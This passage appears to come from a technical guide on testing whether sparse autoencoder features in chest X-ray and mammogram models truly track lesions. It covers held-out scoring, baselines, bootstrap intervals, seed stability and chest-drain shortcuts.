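A real feature with a hit rate of 40% would usually miss the last of these thresholds, even though that rate is twice what chance would give.

The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of patients and score it on another. Let $h_k$ be feature *k*'s true hit rate and $e_k$ the luck in its measured rate, so that the measured rate is $h_k+e_k$. For a feature fixed in advance, the luck averages zero. But the feature with the highest measured rate, $k^*$, tends to have had good luck:

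$$E[h_{k^*}+e_{k^*}]\;\geq\;E[h_{k^*}],\qquad E[h_{k^*}+e'_{k^*}]=E[h_{k^*}]$$

Here $e'$ is the luck on the new patients. It did not affect the choice of feature, so it averages zero and the second score is unbiased. If the researcher tests ten features on the new patients, the threshold for ten applies, and the paper should report all ten scores, because reporting only the best would bring back the same bias on a smaller scale.

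Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on this error for a search through many concepts for one neuron. The same argument works for many features and one finding. For a score that averages *n* independent yes-or-no results, with *M* candidates, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every measured score is within *r* of its true value, where

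$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ at 0.05 and 50 lesions, *r* is 0.19 for one feature and 0.37 for 16,384. Reducing *r* to 0.10 would take 185 lesions for one feature and 670 for the full search. The formula is conservative, so smaller numbers may be enough in practice, but the difference gives an idea of how many fewer lesions are needed with a separate scoring set.

Yan and colleagues also show that for rare concepts, there is much less usable data than the size of the dataset suggests. The uncertainty of recall depends on the number of inputs that contain the concept, the uncertainty of precision on the number that activate the neuron, and the uncertainty of IoU on the number that do either. Adding thousands of normal images therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty of recall.

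#### Practical problems with splitting

The split has to be by patient, because a mass can appear in two views of the same breast. If one view is in the selection set and the other in the scoring set, a lucky match in the first may well recur in the second.

Selection also favours features that are rarely active. If 10% of images have the finding and a feature is active on only three random images, the probability that all three have it is 0.001. Among 16,384 such features, about 16 would look perfectly selective. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reported a related problem with language models, despite using separate text to train the SAE, choose features and test them. The top tokens of the first 12 "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned test. Requiring a minimum number of patients with activations in the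 selection set excludes such features before scoring.

For rare findings, there may be too few lesions to split. The researcher can then divide the patients into five groups, choose a feature using four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for scoring. The average score is a fair estimate of how well the selection procedure works, but it doesn't validate any single feature because each round may choose a different one. VinDr-Mammo has too few boxes around skin retraction even for this.

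Another approach, knockoffs, creates a synthetic partner for each feature that has similar correlations with the other features but no relation of its own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if its association with the label exceeds its partner's by a margin set to limit the expected share of false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) used knockoffs to test 512 SAE features of a small language model for association with text sentiment. Its top discovery was active on 74% of inputs, so a feature with a statistically sound association can still be very broad. Knockoffs can shorten the list of features to compare with radiologists' marks, but the remaining features still need an overlap score.

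Held-out scoring removes only the effect of luck. A feature that is always active in the part of the breast where masses are most common will have a higher hit rate than a random feature, including on new patients.

### Matching, subtracting and intervening: the Klotz study

In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues published a procedure that deals with both luck and coincidental correlation. They trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using one vector per image. The annotations covered 312 bird attributes in one photograph collection and 80 object types in another. These SAEs have no activation maps, but a researcher can apply the same steps to cells.

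#### Matching a group of features

To allow for feature splitting, Klotz and colleagues match a group of features to each annotation. A group counts as active on an image if any of its features is active. The procedure picks the best-matching feature, removes the positive images it accounts for, and looks for the feature that best matches the remaining images. It stops when adding another feature would not raise the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a set size.

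Suppose ten X-rays show an effusion, six on the left side and four on the right. Feature A is active on exactly the six left-sided effusions, B on exactly the four right-sided ones, and C on all ten plus five X-rays without an effusion. C has the highest F1, at 0.80, compared with 0.75 for A. But once the procedure has picked C, no effusions remain to be explained, so the group's F1 stays at 0.80.

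Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend picking features by $F_{0.5}$, a version of F1 that gives precision (*P*) more weight than recall (*R*):

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

This gives A a score of 0.88 and C a score of 0.71. The procedure picks A, removes the six left-sided effusions, and then picks B, which brings the group's F1 to 1.

They recommend using at most three features, since scores changed little beyond that. Choosing the features with the best individual scores worked much worse than the stepwise procedure. For groups of ten features from one SAE with 2,048 features, it scored 0.16 on the object photographs after correction for chance, compared with 0.40 for the stepwise procedure.

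#### Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE

Testing groups of features makes lucky matches even more likely, because 16,384 features can form more than 700 billion groups of three. Klotz and colleagues estimate the effect of luck by running the same matching on an SAE with random weights and subtracting its score. The random SAE's score rose steadily as they increased the number of features from 128 to 4,096, on both datasets and with both image models. Without the subtraction, part of that rise would look like an advantage of large SAEs.

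They also checked whether other measures could distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are to one another, barely differed between the two. The untrained SAE even scored higher than the trained one on a measure of how well an SAE preserves which images are close together.

The subtraction corrects an average, so it can't show which matches are lucky. It may also remove too much, since an untrained SAE still receives the image model's real activations and some of its matches may reflect real information. A researcher should use it alongside held-out scoring.

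#### Changing one attribute

Klotz and colleagues intervened by editing photographs with an image generator. In bird photographs, they replaced one attribute with another, such as a plain breast with a spotted one. In the other photographs, they removed one type of object. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 edited bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 object pairs. People checked every object pair that was kept but only some of the bird pairs, and a blind recheck suggested that about 10% of the unchecked bird pairs were faulty.

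For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the group matched to the added attribute switched on and whether the group matched to the removed one switched off. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in the two groups, counting on as 1 and off as 0, the response score, which they call TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

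Suppose that in 100 pairs, the "spotted" group switches on in 60 and off in 5, while the "plain" group switches off in 50 and on in 10. The average changes are 0.55 and −0.40, so the score is 0.95 out of a possible 2. For pairs where an object only disappears, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero and the maximum score is 1.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, so this test separated them from trained ones most clearly. The edits also changed groups matched to attributes they should have left alone, in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on objects.

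#### Larger dictionaries

With CLIP, the effect of the number of features (the dictionary size) depended on the type of SAE. Each matching score below is the trained SAE's score minus the untrained SAE's score.

| SAE type | Birds: matching | Birds: response | Objects: matching | Objects: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises to a peak at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Levels off around 512 to 1,024 | Falls at larger sizes |
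| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Closely follows matching | Levels off around 512 to 1,024 | Falls at larger sizes |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Roughly level | Levels off around 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Closely follows matching | Stable or still rising at larger sizes | Peaks at 2,048 |

TopK on birds shows most clearly that larger dictionaries can match attributes better but respond worse when those attributes change. A larger dictionary contains more features that happen to occur with an attribute in the photographs, and many of them don't change when the attribute does. In one TopK SAE with 2,048 features, the top four images for the feature matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball.

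The decline was milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, matching and response rose together on birds, but on objects they were almost unrelated for groups of features and negatively related for single features. The results therefore don't support a fixed limit on dictionary size.

The best sizes are also specific to these data. Klotz and colleagues used one vector per photograph, while an SAE trained on mammogram patches has far more vectors to represent. Someone training an SAE for an alignment check would need to compare several sizes on the selection patients.

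### Intervals by patient and by lesion size

A held-out score needs a confidence interval, and treating every box as independent makes that interval too narrow. Suppose a feature hits 24 of 60 boxes (40%), and the boxes come from 30 patients, each with one mass seen in two views. If the boxes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 28% to 52%, well above a chance rate of 20%. If the two views always agree, there are only 30 independent results, and the interval runs from about 22% to 58%.

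Most data fall between these extremes, and the bootstrap handles them without any assumption about how well the views agree:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement until the sample has as many patients as the scoring set. Draw patients with and without the finding separately, to keep their ratio.
2. Include all images and boxes of each patient, as many times as the patient was drawn.
3. Recompute the score for the feature already chosen.
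4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two features, the researcher should compute the difference between their scores in each sample. Their intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because both features are tested on the same easy and difficult patients.

Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to test how stable the choice is. They resample the dataset 100 times, repeat the search each time and count how often each concept is chosen. A researcher can do the same with features on the selection patients. If one feature is chosen in 90 of 100 samples, the choice hardly depends on which patients were included, but if the choice is spread across 40 features, the researcher can't tell from these data which is best. Yan and colleagues resample images, so a researcher whose scans have several views needs to resample patients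 instead. Resampling doesn't correct an inflated score, because every sample comes from the same patients.

A score can fall on new patients just because their lesions are smaller. Suppose a feature hits 25% of small lesions and 80% of large ones. Its hit rate is 62% with 20 small and 40 large lesions, but 43% with 40 small and 20 large ones. Reporting results separately by size would show that the feature hasn't changed. The researcher should set the size limits before scoring and give the number of lesions in each group, since a hit rate of 50% from eight lesions has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84%.

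### Other random seeds

None of these intervals accounts for variation from training the SAE, which starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

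The proportion of features that recur across SAEs varies greatly between settings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a much smaller language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. In a model of patients' clinical records, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds, and it warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

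Gerasimov et al. and the clinical study both counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so two "matching" features could still have noticeably different activation maps. For an alignment check, it makes sense to also compare the maps on the same held-out images.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together occupied much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, although each SAE divided it differently, so they were not simply noise. An image model could therefore represent a finding even though the feature that best matches it changes from seed to seed. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them harmed the model's predictions less. If the same holds for medical images, features for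 rare findings will be among the least reproducible.

A researcher can train about five SAEs with different seeds, run the whole selection procedure on each, and score each chosen feature on the held-out patients. Five IoUs between 0.28 and 0.33 would suggest that the result reflects the image model rather than the choice of seed. If two seeds give 0.30 and the other three give 0.05, the claim should be limited to the SAEs in which the feature appeared. Reporting only the best seed would expand the search from 16,384 features to 81,920.

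## Telling lesion-specific features from features that follow anatomy

Suppose the chest fills 40% of an X-ray, and the box around an enlarged heart fills 20% and lies entirely inside the chest. A feature is active on 5% of the image, and this active area is spread evenly over the chest. The box covers half of the chest, so it contains half of the active area. The IoU is 2.5/(5 + 20 − 2.5) = 0.11. The enrichment is 2.5, because the box contains 50% of the activity but only 20% of the image area. The peak has a 50% chance of falling inside the box.

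The feature is just as active over the rest of the chest as over the heart, so its map doesn't show where in the chest the heart is. Its scores are still better than those of a feature scattered at random over the whole image, which would have an IoU of 0.04, an enrichment of 1 and a hit rate of 20%.

A comparison within the chest makes this obvious. The box covers half of the chest and contains half of the activity, so the enrichment there is 1.0. In general, if a reference region *B* lies inside an organ *O*, the enrichment over the whole image is the product of two factors:

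$$\frac{a_B/a}{|B|/N}=\frac{a_O/a}{|O|/N}\times\frac{a_B/a_O}{|B|/|O|}$$

Here *a* is the total activation in the image, $a_O$ and $a_B$ are the parts inside the organ and the region, and |*O*|, |*B*| and *N* are the numbers of cells in the organ, the region and the image. The first factor measures how concentrated the activation is in the organ. The second, the *organ-conditional enrichment*, measures how concentrated the organ's activation is in the region. In the example, the factors are 2.5 and 1.0, which give a whole-image enrichment of 2.5. A feature with 90% of its activity in the heart box and the rest elsewhere in the chest would have a whole-image enrichment of 4.5 and an organ-conditional enrichment of 1.8, out of a possible 2.

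The first factor can be high even when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues calculated it for the Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network at three sites. The median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both real findings and false alarms. A false alarm usually comes from something else in the chest, so its map also highlights the chest.

Features that follow anatomy are probably common. Wesp and colleagues concluded from their CT and MRI experiments that image models learn structure aligned with anatomy even without organ labels.

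### Five baselines

A baseline is the score a feature could get without responding to the finding. The five baselines below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each rules out an explanation that the previous one leaves open.

| Baseline | What can still beat it without responding to the finding |
|---|---|
| Random placement on the image | A feature active anywhere in the chest |
| Uniform activation within the organ | A feature always active at the base of the right lung, where fluid often collects |
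| Average annotation of other patients | A fixed map whose size or shape happens to suit the score better than the average does |
| Another patient's annotation | A feature that follows each patient's heart, or any bright edge |
| Untrained network | A trained feature for hearts of every size, or for chest drains |

For random placement, the researcher shifts the whole activation map by a random number of cells in each direction, wrapping it around the edges, and rescores it, repeating this about 1,000 times. Scattering the active cells one by one would give the same average overlap, but it would break up the clumps found in real maps. Clumps make chance overlaps more variable, so scattering makes a lucky match look rarer than it is. This baseline is weak but still worth running, because random masks sometimes outperformed established saliency methods in *Saliency-driven explainable deep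 learning in medical imaging*, though the score there was based on the model's predictions rather than on overlap.

To map uniform activation within an organ, a researcher needs an outline of that organ. The public database CheXmask has automatically generated outlines of the lungs and heart for several chest X-ray collections. Chest ImaGenome has boxes around 29 anatomical structures on 242,072 images, according to *Anatomical grounding pre-training for medical phrase grounding* (2025). With these boxes, a researcher can also use a smaller area, such as the base of the left lung. On a mammogram, the area can be the breast without the black background, or only the dense breast tissue.

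The outline has to include the places where the finding occurs. Chapagai and colleagues started with the smallest convex shape around the lungs and heart, then extended it downwards because the original shape would cut across the recesses where fluid collects. The extended outline contained, on average, between 96.3% and 99.0% of the area of a radiologist's annotation, depending on the dataset.

The average annotation shows how well a fixed guess would do:

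1. Align the reference regions of the selection patients with the finding to a standard organ position.
2. For each cell, record the share of patients whose region covers it.
3. Fit this map to the organ in each test image and score it exactly like the feature, with the same number of active cells.

Suppose 60% of pleural effusions are at the base of the right lung and 40% at the base of the left. A feature that always peaks at the right base has a hit rate of 60%. A random point in the lungs might have a hit rate of 15%, so the feature easily beats uniform activation. But the average annotation also peaks at the right base and has the same 60% hit rate, so the feature locates effusions no better than knowing where they usually occur.

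For the fourth baseline, the researcher scores each map against the annotation of another patient with the same finding, again after aligning the organs. The feature that is always active on the right still hits 60%, because swapping annotations doesn't change how many of the effusions are on the right. A feature that finds the effusion on the correct side in 80% of patients, and is active somewhere irrelevant in the rest, drops from 80% to about 42%, since two random patients have their effusions on the same side only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The difference of 38 points is the part of its score that depends on the individual patient.

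A permutation test turns this into a p-value. The researcher shuffles the annotations among the patients *R* times and counts the number of shuffles, *k*, in which the average score is at least as high as with the correct annotations:

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+R}$$

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the observed 80%, *p* is 0.001. The researcher should swap annotations only between images of the same view, and move all of a patient's images together. If the researcher chose the feature using the same patients, they have to repeat that choice for every shuffle. With enough patients, even a tiny difference produces a small *p*, so the researcher should also report the size of the difference.

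This test rules out that a feature simply marks a fixed location, but not that it follows an organ whose position or shape varies. Hearts differ between patients even after the researcher has aligned the lungs, so a feature that follows the heart in every patient will overlap better with the box around a patient's own heart than with the box from another patient.

The last baseline repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of feature, on a network of the same design with random weights. It removes the image model's training, which the correction for an untrained SAE leaves in place. Random filters often respond to brightness or edges, and an effusion is a bright area with an edge against dark lung, so such a filter can follow effusions from patient to patient and pass the permutation test. If a trained feature scores no better than this baseline, its score is not evidence of anything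 the network learned.

### Shuffled scores in an eye-tracking study

Radiologists spend most of their time looking at the lungs and heart, whatever the X-ray shows. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, had to remove this tendency before comparing radiologists' gaze with a model's saliency maps. They used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. For each reading, they built a map with a blurred spot wherever the radiologist's eyes had rested, weighted by how long they rested there.

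They correlated each radiologist's gaze map with the average map of the other four, over all pixels. As a low baseline, they used a filled shape around the lungs, which has no information about abnormalities. The shape's correlation with the gaze maps was 0.637, and a radiologist's was 0.632. The lung shape therefore predicted where radiologists looked as well as another radiologist did.

To correct for this, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues aligned all the gaze maps using boxes around the lungs and heart and averaged them into a map of typical gaze. The *shuffled correlation* subtracts how well a map matches typical gaze from how well it matches the gaze on this particular X-ray:

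$$r_{\text{shuffled}}=r(\text{map},\ \text{gaze on this image})-r(\text{map},\ \text{typical gaze})$$

They also computed a shuffled AUROC. The ordinary AUROC compares a map's values where radiologists looked with its values at random places in the image, while the shuffled version takes the comparison places from the map of typical gaze. The table includes saliency maps from two classifiers, one of which had attention gates (components that learn which parts of the image to emphasise).

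| Map compared with gaze | Correlation | Shuffled correlation | AUROC | Shuffled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| Shape around the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.735 | 0.504 on normal X-rays, 0.507 on abnormal ones |
| Grad-CAM, no attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |

The correction lowered the lung shape's correlation by 0.824 and the radiologists' by 0.604. The shape's correlation ended up below zero because the shape resembles typical gaze more than it resembles anyone's gaze on a given X-ray. The correction also reversed the order of the two models. The model without attention gates had ranked higher because its maps were closer to typical gaze.

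Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can match a radiologist's gaze as well as other radiologists' gaze does. The shuffled correlations support this (0.029 and 0.028), but both are barely above zero, and the radiologists scored higher on the shuffled AUROC. Separating abnormal from normal X-rays is more informative. Radiologists had a shuffled correlation of 0.048 on the 74 abnormal X-rays and −0.056 on the 17 normal ones, so they agreed beyond the usual pattern only on the abnormal X-rays.

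The researcher can apply the same idea to features by comparing a feature's activation in the patient's own reference region with its activation in cells taken from other patients' regions, placed on the same image. A feature that is always active at the lung base scores about 0.5. The drop in score will probably differ from the one in the eye-tracking study, because radiologists look at many healthy places that they would never mark.

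### Saliency maps and an average mask

The average annotation can be hard to beat. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on pneumothorax outlines from SIIM-ACR and pneumonia boxes from another public dataset. The low baseline was the average of all reference regions in the training and validation images, and the high baseline was a network trained to locate the finding. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

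| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask on either dataset. For pneumothorax, three other methods, including Grad-CAM, were not statistically different from the average mask, and four were worse. On the pneumonia boxes, the average mask scores slightly above 0.45 AUPRC even though it ignores the image, so without that baseline, a method's score of 0.45 could be mistaken for good localization.

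The mask was also the same for every X-ray, so a map could beat it partly by following the position of each patient's lungs. An average fitted to each patient would have been harder to beat.

Arun and colleagues also compared trained networks with random ones. On pneumonia, maps from two methods (SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients) overlapped the boxes better when the network had random weights, and two other methods showed no difference. XRAI's maps overlapped them better when the network was trained. But when the researchers randomised all the weights, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays resembled each other. Much of an XRAI map therefore comes from the image and the method rather than from what the network learned.

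Chapagai and colleagues found a similar weakness with newer models. On the findings that radiologists had also marked for comparison, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, well below the radiologists' 0.888. The convolutional network's hit rate was 0.964 for cardiomegaly on the NIH images but 0.053 for pleural thickening on the Hanoi images. The heart's position varies so little that always choosing the center of the usual heart box might score close to 0.964. Pleural thickening is thin and can occur along much of the lung's edge, so a fixed point would do poorly.

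Their maps passed the test with random weights. Randomizing only the final classification layer reduced the average correlation with the original maps to 0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer. But a map can be sensitive to the weights and still highlight the wrong place, as the result for pleural thickening shows.

### Other findings, the healthy side and normal organs

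A feature can beat all five baselines and still be mislabeled. It may respond to several diseases that look alike, or to something about the patient that affects the whole image. Three comparisons help identify such features. All three measure how often the feature is active in a given region, using a cutoff the researcher set on other images.

Suppose four features are each active in 80% of effusions at the lung base.

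| Feature | Effusions | Consolidation in the same place | The patient's healthy side | The same place in patients without a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 78% | 10% |

Only feature A can accurately be called "effusion". Feature B responds to any white area at the lung base. It follows disease, so a broader name might fit, but an overlap score calculated only on effusions would be the same for A and B. Feature C responds to the lung base itself. Feature D is active on both sides in sick patients and rarely active in healthy ones, so it probably responds to a property of the whole image, such as the blur from a portable machine.

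#### Other findings in the same place

The comparison with other findings requires annotations of several diseases, which VinDr-CXR and CheXlocalize both have. Diseases often occur together, and an effusion commonly compresses the lung next to it, so the researcher should use images with only one of the two findings being compared. The regions also need to be similar in size. If the effusions are three times as large as the areas of consolidation, a feature that activates at random is more likely to activate in an effusion.

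On a mammogram, it is natural to compare a mass feature's activity on masses with its activity on calcifications and on dense but healthy tissue. A feature that is as active on dense tissue as on masses may still have a good average IoU if most test patients have fatty breasts.

#### The opposite side

Using the patient's healthy side for comparison keeps the machine, the exposure, the patient's age and most other properties of the image constant. The researcher mirrors the reference region across the midline of the chest, or places it on the same view of the other breast, and asks a radiologist to confirm that the area is normal. The results are paired, so a sign test is enough. If the feature is more active on the affected side in 34 of 40 patients and less active in 6, the probability of a result at least that lopsided in favour of the affected side by chance is about 4 in a million.

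The two sides of the chest aren't exact mirror images, however. The heart takes up more of the left side, and the liver pushes up the diaphragm on the right. Suppose a feature follows the left border of the heart, and its activation in healthy people is 0.8 higher on the left than on the right. If the difference is also 0.8 in patients with a left-sided effusion, it could be mistaken for a response to the effusion, but subtracting the normal difference leaves zero.

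The comparison isn't possible for the heart, which has no counterpart on the other side, or for patients with the finding on both sides. It also can't rule out that a feature is responding to an object doctors placed on the affected side.

#### The same organ without the finding

Normal images are the most important comparison for cardiomegaly. Normal hearts have no boxes, but automatic heart outlines can be used instead. The measure has to be the average or highest cell activation inside the outline, because the total rises with heart size.

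Patients with and without the finding differ in other ways, so the researcher should compare people of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same view on the same kind of machine. For a finding that varies by degree, such as an enlarged heart, it also helps to check how a feature's activity changes with severity. The outlines give the width of each heart relative to the chest. A feature for enlargement should become more active as this ratio rises through the borderline range, while a feature for the heart in general should stay level.

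For findings that can occur in many places, such as masses, the researcher can copy each patient's reference region to the same position in the image of a matched patient without a finding. The copy gives each lesion a control region of the same size and location.

### Drains and other objects that accompany a finding

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and a model can learn to use it as a sign of pneumothorax. Because the drain appears on the affected side near the trapped air, a feature that detects drains can look specific to pneumothorax when compared with the healthy side and with normal patients.

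In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier trained on NIH chest X-rays and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The cases without a drain matter more in practice because those patients have not yet been treated.

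*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported the same pattern on NIH and Stanford X-rays. In one of its experiments, the AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) recorded chest drains and pneumothorax size in 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 74.9% had a drain, compared with 12.7% of the controls. One of the study's algorithms had an AUROC of 0.767 for cases with a drain and 0.601 for cases without. Doctors may drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, but size probably doesn't explain this difference. The gap between the lung and the chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of the cases with a drain and 41% of those without.

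They then varied which group had drains. The same algorithm reached an AUROC as high as 0.856 when only the pneumothorax cases had drains, but it could not distinguish the two groups when only the controls had them.

A later algorithm, trained with an outline of every pneumothorax, did much better than the earlier one on images without a drain (0.831), and the gap between these and images with a drain (0.892) was smaller. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines, but they had also added images from other hospitals, which may explain some of the improvement. The earlier algorithm depended heavily on drains even though it was trained with outlines for 47% of its positive images.

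The size of the effect varies between models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on 17 successive stages of MedCLIP's image network. The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. In the first 13 stages, the classifiers' confidence was about equally low for all groups of patients. After that, it rose most for patients with a pneumothorax, but was also higher for healthy patients with a drain than for healthy patients without one. Drain features may therefore be more likely in the late layers, where researchers also usually look for disease features.

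#### Testing a feature with four groups

To find out whether a feature responds to the pneumothorax or the drain, the researcher needs images with only a pneumothorax, only a drain, both, and neither. In the example below, a feature for drains and a feature for pneumothorax have the same problem as the models above. The last two rows combine the groups so that three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases and one-eighth of the controls have a drain, which is close to the proportions in Rueckel and colleagues' study.

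| Images on which the feature is active | Drain feature | Pneumothorax feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | 90% | 75% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 15% | 70% |
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 85% | 8% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| All pneumothorax cases | 71% | 74% |
| All controls | 15% | 5% |

The two features have similar totals. Only the second and third rows, where the drain and the pneumothorax occur separately, show which feature responds to which.

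The overlap score may help, but not reliably. Arun and colleagues point out that much of a drain can lie outside the outlined pneumothorax, which would lower a drain feature's IoU. The feature's hit rate could still be high, because the tip of the drain often sits in the space where the air collects. The researcher can outline the drain on a few dozen images and check whether the feature is active on the drain or on the part of the pneumothorax away from it.

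SIIM-ACR is suited to this test because some of its images also have drain labels, which *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used alongside the outlines. Automatic drain labels are riskier. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays without pneumothorax from their set, and three labelled "no drain" showed one. Such errors put X-rays with drains into the "neither" group and make a drain feature look less specific to drains. The group with a drain but no recorded pneumothorax also needs careful interpretation, because Rueckel and colleagues warn that some of these patients may still have a little air that isn't visible on the X-ray.

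A simpler option is to leave out all images with a drain, as *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did. Its models reached an AUROC above 0.94, so a network can learn to detect a pneumothorax without drains as a cue. But if the model under test was trained on images with drains, removing those images from the test set only shows how the feature behaves when no drain is present. The researcher still needs images of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax to find out whether a drain alone activates the feature.

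Comparing the four groups works for any object that someone can label, such as a pacemaker with an enlarged heart or a biopsy marker with a breast mass, but someone has to think of the object first. One way to find candidates is to read through the model's errors, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did. They also tried grouping the test images automatically by their activations. Among pneumothorax cases, this produced one group with many errors, in which 17% had a drain, and one with few errors, in which 84% did, a difference that a radiologist would easily notice when looking at the groups side by side.

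### When location is legitimate evidence

Radiologists use location too, so it may seem wrong to penalise a feature for depending on it. Fluid in a standing patient sinks to the base of the lung, so a white area there is more likely to be an effusion than a similar one higher up. Suppose 10% of patients have an effusion at the lung base and 1% have one in the upper chest, and that a certain appearance is 20 times as common with an effusion as without. When that appearance is present at the base, the odds of an effusion are 1/9 × 20, a probability of 69%. In the upper chest, they are 1/99 × 20, a probability of 17%. A good effusion feature could reasonably be more active at the base for the same appearance.

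This defence holds if the location helps distinguish the finding from others that look like it and the feature stays inactive there when the finding is absent. Feature A in the earlier table could meet both conditions. Feature C, which is active at every lung base, uses only the first part of the calculation, the 10%, which is the same for every patient.

Relying on location is harder to defend for a breast mass. Masses are more common in the upper outer part of the breast, but they also occur elsewhere, and a feature that misses those reflects where masses usually occur in the population. The defence also depends on the patient's position. When a patient lies down, fluid spreads out behind the lung and trapped air moves towards the front, so a location learned from standing patients can be wrong for patients imaged lying down in intensive care.

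Shuffled scores are too strict for a feature that uses location properly, because they subtract everything the usual position predicts. For cardiomegaly, even a perfect feature may have little score left. Calculating the same shuffled score for a second radiologist, as in the eye-tracking study, provides a check. If the radiologist's score also falls almost to zero, the finding's position varies too little for this test, and the feature has to be judged by the comparison with normal hearts instead.

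For findings whose position varies, the researcher can use the average annotation to sort the test lesions by how common their location is, and calculate recall separately for the quarter in the least common locations. A radiologist would also find some of those lesions harder, so the researcher should compare the drop in the feature's recall with the drop in a second radiologist's. If the feature's recall falls from 0.80 to 0.10 and the radiologist's from 0.90 to 0.75, the feature depends on location far more than the diagnosis requires.

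## Testing whether the feature responds to the lesion and whether the model uses it

An overlap score compares the feature's activation map with the region radiologists marked, without changing the image or the model. A researcher can test whether the feature responds to the lesion by erasing the lesion from the image and checking whether the activation drops. The researcher can then test whether the model uses the feature by removing the feature inside the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

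A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, the model's diagnosis may depend on a feature that responds to chest drains rather than to the lesion. Removing a feature that does respond to masses may barely change the diagnosis, because other features carry the same information.

### Erasing the lesion from the image

The usual method is inpainting, in which a program replaces the pixels inside the radiologist's outline with plausible tissue. The researcher then compares the feature's activation before and after the edit. Klotz and colleagues' edited bird photographs use the same idea, and Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) applied it to the human brain in *From Activation to Specificity*. They removed a concept from each picture, left the rest unchanged, and used a model to predict how the brain would respond. Without this comparison, a large fraction of the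 brain regions they linked to a concept would have been false positives.

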